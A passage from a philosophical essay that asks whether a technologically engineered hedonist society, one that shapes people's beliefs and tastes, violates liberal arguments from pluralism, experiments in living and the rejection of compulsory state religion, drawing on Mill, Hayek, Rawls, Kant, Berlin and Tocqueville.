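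The American philosopher David Lewis set out a philosophical version of the truce view in *Mill and milquetoast* (1989). He imagined an Inquisitor who is a sincere utilitarian and believes that heresy leads to eternal torment. Mill's arguments for the benefits of free discussion wouldn't persuade the Inquisitor, because he believes no earthly benefit outweighs an eternity in hell. According to *Lewis, Mill, and Milquetoast*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, Lewis rejected the search for a single argument for tolerance that would persuade every side, since such an argument fails for the beliefs people hold most strongly.

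Lewis suggested that people need not argue with the Inquisitor at all. They can organise to make sure he fails, just as they put up nets to keep sharks away from beaches rather than reasoning with them. Argument can come afterwards, because the fight changes the facts on which a utilitarian argument depends. An Inquisitor with no hope of winning would cause suffering and save no souls, so by his own principle he should leave heretics alone.

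On this view, hedonists who would like to reorganise other people's lives leave them alone today because they have no way of doing it. In the machine society, whoever controlled the system that managed everyone's surroundings would have the means, and so would no longer need a truce with people who disagreed.

The truce view predicts behaviour fairly well, but some groups that first accepted toleration as a truce seem to have come to hold it as a principle. Rawls thought that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council could support constitutional democracy, which sixteenth-century Catholicism could not. A defender of the truce view can answer that the Church changed its teaching only after it had lost most of its power to persecute, and this example can't settle which interpretation is right.

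The view is weaker as an account of right and wrong. Louis XIV could win, but the Protestants he persecuted had just as much reason to complain. Rawls himself had little to say to an Inquisitor beyond calling his doctrine unreasonable, and he admitted that people with such doctrines can keep to a constitution only as a truce. An argument may still be sound if it fails to persuade a fanatic, though the rest of society may also need ways to restrain him.

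### Will disagreement last?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib extend the argument from pluralism into the far future in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). They defend markets under democratic government, and one of their five arguments for democracy is that it helps people with conflicting values compromise. Elections give different groups some influence, legislatures let them bargain explicitly, and rights protect minorities. Goldstein and Salib expect compromise to become more important, because enhanced humans, computer emulations of human minds and AIs of many designs may have a wider range of goals than people do now. New technology could also make conflict between them more destructive.

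This argument requires future agents who actually differ. Goldstein and Salib infer more disagreement from a greater range of possible minds, but a world could contain a billion copies of a single mind. In discussing whether AIs should vote, they note that AIs are cheap to produce and their makers can tune their preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power could in effect buy an election. One remedy they suggest is a law requiring random ideological variation whenever AIs reproduce. Diversity would then be partly a product of the constitution, and liberals could no longer treat it simply as a fact that a constitution has to cope with.

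Goldstein and Salib also reply to the fear of lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent. In the version they criticise, lock-in requires a single institution with unchallenged military and economic dominance. They answer that no such institution has ever existed, that elections, divided powers and rights work against one, and that people with different values would have little reason to agree to create it. This is a good answer to anyone who expects lock-in to come from one large agreement, but it is less reassuring about the gradual routes that Frischmann and Selinger describe, which involve no such agreement.

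### A machine that ends the disagreement

Locke's second argument assumes that force cannot produce sincere belief, and Rawls assumes that free people will keep disagreeing. Suppose a machine could change beliefs without force, by adjusting the company a girl keeps, the stories she hears and her mood when she hears them. By twenty, she would sincerely agree with everyone else that a pleasant life is all anybody could want. She would have the inward persuasion that Locke thought no magistrate could produce.

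In that society, the argument from civil peace gives little reason to leave ends to individuals. The argument is that people who disagree will otherwise fight, and these people don't disagree. Peace might not even require agreement if the machine could keep quarrelsome groups apart and everyone in a good mood. Peace would still be a reason for caution beforehand, since people who saw the machine coming might resist it violently. If it later broke down, a population with no practice in living with disagreement might cope badly. But these are reasons to build the machine carefully, and a hedonist could accept them.

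Locke's third argument holds up better because it applies even if rulers can change minds. If every country had its own machine, people's deepest beliefs would depend on where they were born. A single machine for the whole world would remove that difference, but everyone's ends would then depend on its builders' opinion, and there would be no other country to compare against if the builders were wrong.

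The argument that holds up best is that power must be justifiable to the people who live under it. Rawls described two ways to seek stability for a political conception. One is to decide what is right and then bring others round, with penalties if necessary. The other is to require that the conception win support by addressing each citizen's reason. He accepted only the second, because the first merely shows how people in power can satisfy themselves that they are acting properly. A machine that shapes people's beliefs, however gently, brings them round very efficiently without addressing their reason.

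The demand also applies on the day the builders start, before the machine has removed any disagreement. Suppose the accountant's sister is one of the builders, and she tells her brother that in ten years he will be glad. She may be right. But anyone with such a machine could truthfully promise the same for any doctrine, so the promise gives him no reason to prefer hers. If she has better reasons, she can offer them now, while he can still judge them for himself. His later agreement can't justify what she did to get it, because the machine would have produced that agreement whether or not the plan was good.

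Locke allowed the magistrate to persuade but not to compel, and Goldstein and Salib set a similar limit for a superintelligent AI that has reflected on values. It could propose its conclusions and defend them in public, but it would have no special power to put them into effect. This limit is harder to enforce on a machine that shapes belief, because it would put its conclusions into effect by changing people's minds. Liberals would have to distinguish between giving people reasons and managing the conditions in which they form beliefs.

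An obvious objection to Rawls is that he also relied heavily on upbringing. In his just society, people who grow up under fair institutions come to support them, which keeps the institutions stable, but nobody asks for their consent as children. Rawls would reply that their allegiance must be reasoned and informed, and that the principles of justice and the arguments for them must be open to everyone. Citizens who learn how their schooling formed them may keep their liberal views or lose them. A machine society could meet the same standard by publishing its methods and leaving people able to reject what it had taught them, but it could then no longer guarantee their agreement.

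Rawls's demand concerns the state, but it would seem to apply even though companies might build the machine one product at a time. He distinguished political power from the power of a church or a club partly because people do not enter political society voluntarily and cannot simply leave it. Both would also be true of a machine that no one could unplug, whoever owned it.

A hedonistic utilitarian can reject the demand itself. She can say that whether a use of power is justified depends on its results, and that one generation's objections count for little against the happiness of all later generations. Rawls would call her view unreasonable, but, as he said of Boniface's doctrine, an unreasonable view is not necessarily false.

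## Do free experiments in living teach something a machine could not find out?

Frischmann and Selinger's second reason for the ideal of self-chosen ends is that it lets people learn by experiment how to live. If they are right, a society that chose everyone's ends for them would lose a way of finding this out, as well as some freedom. They give this reason in a single sentence, and the fullest arguments for it come from Mill and the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek.

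### Mill's experiments of living

Mill defended free speech partly by arguing that people are fallible and that most accepted truths are only half true. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he applied the same reasoning to conduct. He wanted people to be free to try "different experiments of living", as long as they did so at their own risk, so that they could show in practice what a way of life was worth.

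Mill thought it absurd to live as if earlier generations had learned nothing, and he expected parents and teachers to pass on what experience had established. But he thought adults have to judge how far a custom applies to them, and he gave three reasons why it might serve them badly. The people who formed the custom may have had too little experience, or misread it. They may have read it correctly, but the custom may not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. And even if a custom is sound and suits them, people who follow it merely because it is the custom get no practice in judging, and Mill thought judgement improves only with use.

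Suppose an accountant lives in a town where, by custom, a man of forty with a good salary stays where he is. The custom may be wrong because few people there have ever tried anything else. It may also be right for nearly all of them and wrong for him, since the same routine can keep one person's faculties in good order and crush another's. Mill observed that a man cannot get a coat or a pair of boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he thought lives were at least as hard to fit.

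Mill admitted that few people would ever improve on established practice, but he thought everyone else depended on those few. He argued that when a reformer forces improvements on an unwilling people, there is only one source of ideas, whereas under liberty there are "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". His argument about fit does not depend on his historical evidence, which was poor. He credited Europe's progress to its diversity and described China as having stood still for thousands of years, which no historian would now accept.

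Mill also valued practice in judging for its own sake, apart from anything it helps people discover. He imagined automatons in human form that build houses, try cases and even say prayers, and he thought it would be a loss to exchange human beings for them. By the same reasoning, a machine that found the best life for everyone and guided them into it would leave out something valuable. But a hedonist does not count the exercise of judgement as good in itself, so to persuade her Mill needs the claim that free people discover things.

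### Hayek's argument from ignorance

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek based his case for freedom chiefly on human ignorance. The knowledge a society uses is scattered among its members, and much of it consists of skills, habits and familiarity with particular circumstances that nobody has written down. Hayek thought the difference in knowledge between the wisest and the most ignorant person was trivial compared with all the knowledge a civilisation uses. He wrote that defenders of liberty differ from other political thinkers in counting themselves and the wisest among the ignorant.

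If nobody knows enough to predict who will find a better way of doing something, a freedom that one person in a million uses may be worth more to the majority than a freedom they all use. The only way to make sure that this unknown person has it is to give it to everyone. On this view, people gain from freedom mostly through what others do with it. The accountant's neighbours may learn something by watching him even if they have no wish to enter a monastery themselves.

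Hayek applied the argument to ends as well as means. The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, also published his explanation in *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an extract from the book. In a free society, he argued, new ends arise among a few people and may in time become the ends of most. He accepted organisations and groups that live by a common plan, but objected to giving one agency the exclusive right, and the power, to stop others from trying something else. He also imagined a society that permitted only what the best existing knowledge approved. It might eventually predict the result of every action and avoid all disappointment, but it would then stop learning, because nothing unexpected would happen.

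Hayek's account works better for means than for ends. If a farmer tries a new plough, the harvest shows whether it was an improvement. For ends, Hayek thought the final test was the decline of groups with the "wrong" beliefs, but survival is a poor test of a good life. A miserable people with many children may replace a contented people with few. Hayek warned against inferring what our values ought to be from the fact that they evolved, yet he offered no better test than survival.

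Hayek also conceded that there would be little case for liberty if people were omniscient and knew their own future wants as well as how to satisfy them. A reply on the economics website Econlib (2017) objected that this "badly overstates" the point, and that a strong case for freedom would remain. That seems right, because knowing what someone wants does not oblige anyone to let them have it. But the remaining case would not be about learning, so a machine that greatly reduced ignorance would still weaken Hayek's argument.

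Hayek was thinking of what a single ruler could know. Sensors on billions of bodies could collect far more, including much of the local knowledge he had in mind. Wants that nobody has formed yet would be harder to predict because, as he noted, individual liberty makes complete foresight impossible. The machine society could get around this by making people more predictable, but it would then resemble the society he imagined that had stopped learning.

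### What a trial is worth

Simple figures show how trying something can pay even when it looks worse on average. Suppose a known way of life yields 7 a year, in units of whatever makes a life good. An untried one yields either 2 or 10 a year with equal chance, an average of 6. Someone who had only one year to live should take the 7. Over ten years, someone who tries the new life for one year and then keeps the better of the two can expect more:

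- never trying: 10 × 7 = 70
- trying, if the new life is good: 10 × 10 = 100
- trying, if it is bad: 2 + (9 × 7) = 65
- expected total from trying: (100 + 65) ÷ 2 = 82.5

On average, the accountant loses 1 unit in the first year of the trial. If it goes well, he gains 3 units in each of the next nine years, and if it goes badly, he returns to his old life and loses nothing more. The trial is worthwhile only because he can return. If the monastery kept everyone who entered for the full ten years, entering would yield 60 units on average, and he would do better to stay at the office.

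Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". *Utopia?* applies the idea to whole societies, arguing that the "social option value" of leaving a wide range of opportunities open generally exceeds what a society could gain by optimising its systems in the present. American society, at least, therefore tends to leave its institutions and shared resources underdetermined, meaning that they do not fix in advance how people will use them. A public road, for example, serves journeys that its builders never thought of.

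*Utopia?* acknowledges in a footnote that openness is not always worth more. If the known life already yielded 9.5 a year, never trying anything else would give 95, while a trial would give only 93.75 on average. A society that is already very good has less to gain from experiments, and the builders of a happiness machine would say that theirs was such a society.

Mill's remark about coats adds that people differ in what suits them. Suppose the new life suits half the population and not the other half, and nobody can tell in advance who is who, so one person's trial cannot settle the matter for the others. On the same figures, a rule that gave everyone the life with the better average would yield 70 each, while letting each person try the new life would yield 82.5 on average.

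If the new life suits either everyone or no one, one pioneer is enough to show which. The people who watch can then expect 83.5, slightly more than the pioneer, because they skip the risky year. Each person would rather someone else went first, so a free society may well have too few experiments.

### Mill's breakdown as a test

All these figures assume a single scale for scoring a life. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that living by a conception of the good can test that conception. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), she treated Mill's own youth as a test of the conception held by Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, who held that pleasures differ in amount but not in kind.

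Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* (1873) that his father, an ally of Bentham's, believed education should attach pleasure to whatever benefits mankind and pain to whatever harms it. Mill's teachers relied on praise and blame, reward and punishment. At fifteen he read Bentham, decided to reform the world, and staked his whole happiness on that aim. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted happened at that instant. He realised that he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for.

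Mill went on working through the winter out of habit. He thought he was unhappy because his training had tied his pleasures to their objects artificially, and his habit of analysing everything had worn the ties away. He still believed that caring about mankind would make him happy, but believing this did not make him care. His gloom began to lift when he read, in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, how a boy whose father had just died resolved to take his place in the family. The scene moved Mill to tears. Wordsworth's poems helped him further in 1828, and he came to think that feelings need cultivation as much as the intellect does.

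In *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schliesser quotes Anderson's criterion for such a test. A conception of the good must let a person understand herself in a way that she finds compelling and that explains both her crisis and her recovery. Bentham's theory offered Mill no remedy. If pleasures differ only in amount, and training can attach them to anything, it is also hard to see what was wrong with the pleasures his father had given him. On Anderson's reading, the experience supported ranking some goods as higher in kind than others. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, a study of Mill's debt to Wordsworth, similarly says that the crisis came when Mill realised that it was psychologically impossible to live by Bentham's view.

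Mill's breakdown showed that someone whose teachers had trained him from childhood to enjoy the general good could lose that enjoyment altogether, a result his father had never considered. Other people could easily have missed this evidence, since Mill confided in no one and kept giving speeches at his debating society.

It was still only one case, with nothing to compare it to. The editor's introduction to Liberty Fund's *Mill on Ethics & Religion* quotes Mill's remark that the common picture of a Benthamite as a mere reasoning machine was "not altogether untrue" of him for two or three years, so the strict trial was short. Mill also thought many others had probably been through something similar. He may simply have been ill and might have broken down under any philosophy.

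Even after the test, Mill wrote that he had never wavered in believing that happiness is the end of life. He gave up only aiming at it directly, because he now thought that people find happiness when they fix their minds on something else. A hedonist can accept all of this and add that Bentham's scale would have correctly recorded Mill's misery in 1826. His breakdown therefore counts much more against Bentham's picture of how pleasures arise and last than against pleasure as the measure of a life.

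Anderson's criterion answers the hedonist only if a true conception of the good must help the person who holds it understand herself. The hedonist can deny this and reply that a theory of how bones heal can be correct without comforting a man with a broken leg. But a conception of the good is also supposed to guide how people live, so it would be strange if nobody could live by the true one.

People do change their minds about ends after living by them, often for reasons they can explain, so a commenter on Schliesser's post went too far in arguing that trial and error can settle questions about means but not about what the good is. After a year in the monastery, the accountant might say that comfort had mattered less to him than he had supposed. This would give his sister something to think about, though she could reasonably weigh his experience differently.

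In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed a more formal test, on which the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. In *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that Mill meant the distinction this test draws between higher and lower pleasures partly to show that utilitarians must support liberty, although he doubts that this was the argument Mill wanted in the end. Freedom helps because only people who have tried both pleasures can judge between them, but the test does not require that they chose to try them.

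### A machine that runs the trials

The hedonist's best reply is that the figure of 82.5 does not depend on who decides to make the trial, and that a system that planned ten years ahead would order it. A capable optimiser would eliminate only the experiments whose harms outweighed their benefits.

The machine could also run the remaining experiments better than free people do. Those who enter monasteries mostly want to be there, so their contentment is weak evidence of how anyone else would fare. The machine could assign people to monasteries at random and compare them with similar people who stayed in their jobs. It could run thousands of trials at once, stop the bad ones after a week and pass the results on to everybody, without waiting for volunteers. If it could predict from people's data whom a new life would suit, it could avoid the failures. In the case where the new life suits half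 the population, this would raise the average from 82.5 to 85, because half would get 100 and the rest 70.

This reply succeeds if the measure of a good life is already settled. A planner can run experiments too, and one with good instruments may learn faster than free people do.

Robert Owen tried something of the kind two centuries ago at New Lanark in Scotland, where he ran the cotton mills and village and managed his workers' housing, schooling and conduct. He called it an experiment. He thought the best government was the one that produced the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Schliesser considers the results impressive and notes that the village was very profitable. He credits Owen with seeing that better housing and education made workers more productive, and that children who started work later would be worth more to an employer. But Owen shared no data that would let anyone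 check his methods.

Owen declared his principles universal and proposed to apply them to the whole nation from above. The results at New Lanark could not have justified this, because he had decided beforehand what would count as success. He also had the village children taught his principles from an early age, so their agreement was not independent evidence that he was right.

Schliesser contrasts Owen with the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, who also thinks of experiments in living as something groups do over time. Muldoon argues in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living* (2015) that people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives justifies a political culture. Owen later turned to small communities organised from below, the best known being New Harmony in Indiana.

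### Who keeps the score?

Suppose the machine sends a thousand office workers, chosen at random, to monasteries for a year. They get up at five and miss their friends, and their average pleasure falls from 7 to 2 out of 10. The machine sends them home and records a failure. Some of them protest that it was the best year of their lives because it brought them closer to God, and that any sensible scale would give it a 10. They are disputing whether pleasure was the right thing to measure. More subjects and better sensors could not settle that, because they would only make the measurement of pleasure more precise.

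In a free society, people judge their lives by different standards and argue about the results. Rawls expected reasonable people to go on disagreeing, so a free society may never settle which standard is right either. But while the machine can revise everything except its goal, free people can revise their standards as well as their ways of life.

A separate objection is that engineering people's tastes can make their satisfaction useless as evidence of how good their lives are. Satisfaction is evidence of this only if they would probably have been less satisfied with worse lives. Suppose a woman thinks a new way of life is equally likely to be good or bad for her. If it is good, she has an 80 per cent chance of being satisfied after a year, and if it is bad, a 20 per cent chance. If she is satisfied, she can raise her estimate of the probability that it is good from 50 to 80 per cent. Now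 suppose the system adjusts her tastes so that she has a 99 per cent chance of being satisfied either way. Her satisfaction is then no evidence that the new way of life is good, and her estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

A convinced hedonist can resist the objection about tastes. The objection treats satisfaction as a sign that a life is good, but she thinks a life's goodness is nothing more than the satisfaction in it. On this view, if the woman really enjoys her days, they are good, whoever gave her the taste for them. The hedonist only has to insist that the system measure what people feel, not just what they report, because a system that shaped their reports could produce high scores without any pleasure.

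The objection about the scale is harder for her to answer because it holds even if hedonism is true. No number of pleasure readings could establish that pleasure is the only thing worth measuring. She can consistently reply that she has other arguments for hedonism and does not need the machine to prove it. But then the machine's skill at running trials does not help settle the question that divides her from her brother. Unless she is certain of her answer, she also has the same reason as the accountant to keep the option of going back.

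She might offer to leave one island outside the system, where people could live as they chose and the rest of the world could study the results. Her brother would have little ground to refuse, since the argument from learning requires only enough variety to learn from, not freedom for everyone. But the people studying the island would judge it by tastes the machine had given them, and might see no point in monks getting up at five.

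## Is engineered happiness like a compulsory state religion?

A society whose ruler sets aside an island for dissenters already has an orthodoxy. Frischmann and Selinger write of the machine society that, "although different in some respects", the spread of hedonism through networked smart devices "functions much like an authoritarian government imposing a mandatory state religion".

The sentence describes the spread of hedonism in the present tense, so Frischmann and Selinger's accusation applies to what is already happening in phones, watches and offices, as well as to the finished machine. They say this spread works through "neo-Taylorism", meaning Taylor's factory methods applied to the rest of life. The word "functions" makes the comparison with a compulsory state religion one of effects, so it could hold even if nobody involved had a missionary's motives. They do not list the differences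 between the two, some of which are large.

### What makes a state religion an imposition

A state can have an official religion without forcing it on anyone. England still has an established church, with bishops in the House of Lords, and nobody has to attend it. Under Elizabeth I the same church was compulsory, and it had five features that made it an imposition:

- One official account of the good. In 1559 Parliament prescribed a single prayer book for every parish.
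- Institutions built around that account. Clergy and officeholders had to swear an oath recognising the queen as supreme governor of the church.
- Penalties for dissent. Anyone who missed church on a Sunday owed a fine of twelve pence, and in 1581 Parliament raised the price of staying away to twenty pounds a month.
- Control of upbringing. Nobody could work as a schoolmaster without the church's permission.
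- An authority that commands. The queen and Parliament made the rules, and everyone knew it.

Engineered happiness most resembles a compulsory state religion in its institutions, though the machine society's would reach further. An Elizabethan villager spent a few hours a week in church and the rest in fields and kitchens that served no particular doctrine, whereas every street, kitchen and workplace in the machine society would serve the goal of happiness. The likeness also extends to upbringing. A schoolmaster could drill a child in the catechism, but a system that managed her surroundings from birth could also shape what she enjoyed.

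The comparison with a state religion's official account of the good is more doubtful. The machine need not convert anyone to hedonism, so it would resemble a church whose congregation did not know its priests had a creed. But it would also be more intrusive than Elizabeth's church. Francis Bacon wrote that the queen did not like to make windows into men's hearts, and her government mostly settled for attendance, whereas a machine that maximises happiness has to measure what people feel.

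Today's devices fit this feature badly. The same phone may carry a dieting app, a Bible and a betting site, and the companies behind them mostly want attention or money, whether or not their customers end up happier. Some governments come closer. In *Solving Happiness* (2012), Jules Evans described policymakers who believed that science had found the formula for happiness and that they therefore had a duty to teach it. Evans compared them to Plato's lawgiver, who is physician, tutor and priest in one, and asked what entitles a government to indoctrinate people in its own version of happiness. "Indoctrinate" is a strong word for lessons that people can ignore, but the reasoning does resemble that of an established church, since a ruler who thinks the question of how to live well is settled has little reason to leave it to citizens.

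The comparison fails on penalties. Fines and prison make people unhappy, so a system that maximised happiness would use them only when nothing gentler worked as well, which would rarely happen. It would treat the accountant's wish to enter a monastery as a fault to correct rather than an offence to punish. A hedonist can fairly call this a large difference, since Elizabeth I's government executed Catholic priests.

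The absence of penalties is also a drawback, though, because a machine that engineered happiness well would leave no dissenters to emancipate. Catholic families who paid the fines knew what they believed and what they were giving up for it. Enough of them kept their faith that Parliament finally let Catholics sit as members in 1829.

Refusing a device can already put people at a disadvantage. *Utopia?* predicts that when devices free people's time, employers will expect more work from them, which makes "if you don't like it, don't use it" poor advice. A worker who keeps her phone off in the evening may lose a promotion. But nobody set up that disadvantage to convert her, whereas Parliament imposed its twelve-pence fine for missing church to convert those who stayed away.

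### Threats and manipulation

Fines are a form of coercion, which gets people to comply by threatening them with something worse. A threat leaves a person's judgement intact and relies on it. The Catholic farmer has to understand the fine, weigh it against his conscience and decide, and he can still think the law is wicked. Manipulation interferes with the judgement itself. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power and thinks that distinguishing it from persuasion, coercion and physical force is both important and difficult.

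The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to give her. He might nag her, make her feel guilty or exaggerate the advantages of what he wants. People call all of these manipulation, yet Tonya keeps deliberating, so Irving does not bypass her reason completely, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Other philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. That definition leaves out nagging, which is obvious, but includes a surgeon who mentions a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent death rate because patients are then more likely to agree to the operation.

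The finished machine would count as manipulation on either definition. Philosophers of free will call reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states "global manipulation", and they usually imagine it done by brainwashing or direct work on the brain. A system that managed everyone's surroundings could get the same result slowly and by ordinary means, such as deciding who sits next to whom.

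Smaller interventions are harder to judge. Suppose a man comes home furious, and his house dims the lights and plays slow music until he calms down. If he was furious because he had slept badly, the house has helped him judge clearly. But if his employer had cheated him, it has made the injury seem smaller than it was, much as Irving might put Tonya in a mood that makes his plan look better than it is. Whether the house has manipulated him depends on whether his anger fit the facts, which a system that tracked only his feelings would not check.

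Berlin thought that a reformer who manipulates people towards goals they may not see treats them as objects without wills of their own, even if they benefit. His examples were Helvétius and Bentham, who wanted to use rewards as well as punishments to make people happier. On his view, the machine would degrade people even if it never threatened anyone.

### Imposition without a planner

If the machine society has no master planner, as Frischmann and Selinger allow, it has no one to make threats and so lacks the commanding authority of a state religion.

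Berlin held that coercion implies deliberate interference, but he judged oppression by the part that other people play in frustrating someone's wishes, "with or without the intention of doing so". People who built the machine piece by piece could therefore oppress the accountant without meaning to, though they would not be coercing him. They would have to frustrate his wishes, however, so by this test they would not oppress him if the machine changed his wishes first.

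The debate about free will offers a better argument. Some philosophers think manipulation undermines responsibility because a manipulator is behind it. De Marco and Cyr's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* surveys these views. The usual objection to them is a case in which a natural force has the same effect as a manipulator. If a lightning strike gave a gentle woman a murderer's values overnight, those values would be no more her own than if a brainwasher had put them there. A person can therefore lose control of her ends even if no one took it from her.

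A charge of wrongdoing requires someone to accuse, but it doesn't require a master plan. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators need not aim to subvert anyone's judgement. They are manipulators because they are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. Suppose ten thousand engineers each test two versions of some small feature and keep whichever raises the happiness score. None of them intends to build a machine society, but on Klenk's account they could all be manipulators if none of them cared whether the winning version gave people a reason or influenced them in some other way.

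If no one is in command, a village where everyone goes to church is a closer parallel than Elizabethan England. No law requires them to go, but the church owns the only school and the hall where people find work and spouses. The villagers impose the religion on one another without having decided to.

*Utopia?* describes the machine society in similar terms, as enslavement by our own governing principles "and thus by ourselves". "Ourselves" is misleading, because the people who gladly bought the devices would have closed off other ways of living for people who never wanted one. Once the effect is clear, somebody can usually also act on it. A parliament that could require every device to work without a connection, and chose not to, would share responsibility for the result even though it hadn't planned it.

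### Kant, Berlin and Tocqueville on kind rulers

Liberals worried about benevolent rulers long before smart devices existed. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant wrote that nobody may compel him to be happy in accordance with someone else's conception of welfare. He called a government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children the greatest despotism conceivable. Such subjects must wait passively for the head of state to judge how they ought to be happy, and they depend on his kindness for him to want them to be happy at all.

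According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, Kant elsewhere used "despotism" for a state in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out. His separate objection to paternal government is about the state's purpose. He argued that people disagree about what happiness is and keep changing their minds, so no fixed principle of law can rest on it. He thought the state could promote prosperity, for instance by restricting imports, but only to keep the commonwealth strong enough to secure everyone's rights.

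The machine's builders could reply that it would not apply one recipe for happiness to everybody, because it could detect what pleases each person and adjust as that changed. But it would still take away people's freedom to seek happiness in their own way, which is what Kant wanted the law to protect.

Later in the essay, Kant argued that a people cannot fix the doctrines of its state religion by law for ever, because that would stop its descendants from correcting past mistakes. He added that a ruler cannot impose on a people any law that it could not impose on itself. His argument applies directly to a machine that no later generation could switch off, even if everyone alive when it started had welcomed it. Kant allowed subjects to criticise such a religious law in public but not to resist it, whereas Frischmann and Selinger call for political resistance.

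Berlin warned against a mistake in reasoning. A ruler may begin by claiming to know what is good for a man better than the man does, which is sometimes true. He may then claim that the man's "real" self, rational and hidden, already wants this good, and conclude that nothing he does to the man counts as force. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what the man would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

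Berlin's warning applies to a salesman for the machine, who might say that it gives people what they would want if they thought clearly. It applies less well to the machine itself. The people Berlin describes struggle while their rulers tell them they are free, but people in the machine society would have no reason to struggle, because the system would have changed their actual selves. An honest hedonist doesn't need to claim that people have a hidden self either. The accountant's sister can say that her brother would be happier at the office and admit that no part of him wants to go back.

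The account that best fits the machine is by the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville, in the second part of *Democracy in America* (1840). He observed that the Roman emperors were violent towards a few people but left the details of most private lives alone. They lacked the information and administrative means to direct everyone in detail, even if they had thought of it. He feared that democratic nations would produce a milder and far more extensive despotism, which would "degrade men without tormenting them".

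Tocqueville pictured a crowd of equal and isolated people, all busy with small pleasures. A power above them would foresee their needs, manage their main concerns and work willingly for their happiness, but insist on being its sole agent and judge. Unlike parents, who prepare their children to manage without them, this power would keep people in childhood for good. It would soften and bend their wills without breaking them, through small, uniform rules that seldom force anyone to act but constantly hold people back.

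Unlike a compulsory state religion, the power Tocqueville describes hardly needs to punish anyone, and in this respect it resembles the machine. It also works through minor matters, which he thought especially dangerous because control over them wears people down without ever provoking them to resist. Sensors would supply the information that the emperors lacked. Tocqueville doubted that "despotism" and "tyranny" were the right words for something so new, so he described it because he could not find a better name. He thought it could develop alongside elections, with citizens consoling themselves that they had chosen their own guardians.

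Tocqueville's criticism only partly fits the machine society. He expected his mild power to make people timid and dull, so a machine that produced happy sages would escape that part of the criticism, though it would still be the sole agent of their happiness. He was also describing a government, whose rules citizens could at least read. He recommended private associations, a free press and strong courts as protection, but these help people who know they have something to complain about, and few people in the machine society would know that.

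### Every society favours some ways of living

Frischmann and Selinger accept that every society shapes its members' ends. A defender of the machine can add that somebody has to arrange people's surroundings and may as well arrange them for happiness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forcing them. Passengers on a crowded subway train inevitably bump into one another, but that does not entitle a passenger to bump a job rival out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, people will always be subject to some accidental influences, but that alone does not entitle anyone to influence them deliberately by non-rational means.

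The example defeats the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't show that liberal societies are any better than the machine, because they also influence people deliberately. A school does this when it praises and rewards children for respecting classmates of every religion.

Frischmann and Selinger want people to build freedom into the environments they design, rather than leave their surroundings undesigned. They also concede in a footnote to *Utopia?* that whether an environment leaves too much or too little open depends on a baseline, which a society's values have to supply. Their ideal of freedom is therefore another value for a society to design around.

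Liberalism differs in that people can turn against it, as Rawls allowed. A child who learns to read at a liberal school can later read a theologian who despises liberalism, and may enter a convent as a result. Kant's argument about descendants points to another difference, since later generations can amend a liberal constitution but would find it very hard to change a machine that had raised each of them to approve of it.

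These differences don't make liberal societies neutral in their effects. A sect that survives by keeping its children ignorant of other ways of life will lose members once those children go to a liberal school. Its elders may well feel that they live under someone else's state religion. Liberals can answer that the children are free to come back, but they cannot honestly deny that the sect has lost something.

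### Authoritarian or illiberal?

Frischmann and Selinger's comparison is with an authoritarian government, but a society can be illiberal without being authoritarian. In *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere*, the political scientist Marlies Glasius (2018) distinguishes illiberal practices, which infringe on people's autonomy and dignity, from authoritarian practices, which sabotage accountability and so threaten democracy. The article's example of both is the US National Security Agency's secret mass collection of data. Gathering the data intrudes on private lives, and keeping the programme secret prevents voters from judging it.

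A practice, in this sense, is a pattern of actions in an organised setting, so it can be authoritarian or illiberal without a dictator. Glasius (2018), in *What authoritarianism is … and is not*, argues that both kinds of practice occur in democracies as well as in authoritarian states. *We Should Worry About Authoritarian Practices, Not Just Populist Leaders* extends the study of authoritarianism to institutions below and beyond the state, so a company's practices could count. The chapter *Illiberal Practices* finds strands of illiberalism in all contemporary societies. Calling the machine society illiberal is therefore not very informative unless one adds how illiberal it is.

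On these definitions, a system is authoritarian when a group controls it and stops the people under it from learning how it works, questioning it or removing those in charge. A government that ran the machine and hid its methods would qualify. An employer today would also qualify, on a small scale, by making staff wear mood sensors, hiding how the scoring worked and firing anyone who asked about it.

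"Illiberal" is the better word when the methods are public and voters can change them, but the system still determines people's ends for them. It also suits the gradual, unplanned route, as long as companies and public offices keep the process going. If the machine society came about without any organised activity, people would have lost freedom, but neither word would apply because there would be no practice to describe.

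A fully successful machine would be harder to classify. Its managers could publish everything and hold elections every year, yet face no awkward questions, because the machine had formed the beliefs by which citizens judged them. If the managers had shaped those beliefs to protect their own position, it would be accurate to call the system authoritarian, since they would have undermined accountability even without keeping secrets. "Illiberal" would be fairer if the citizens' approval was only a by-product of making them happy, though they would be just as unlikely to change anything.

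## Could enough happiness justify taking the choice away?

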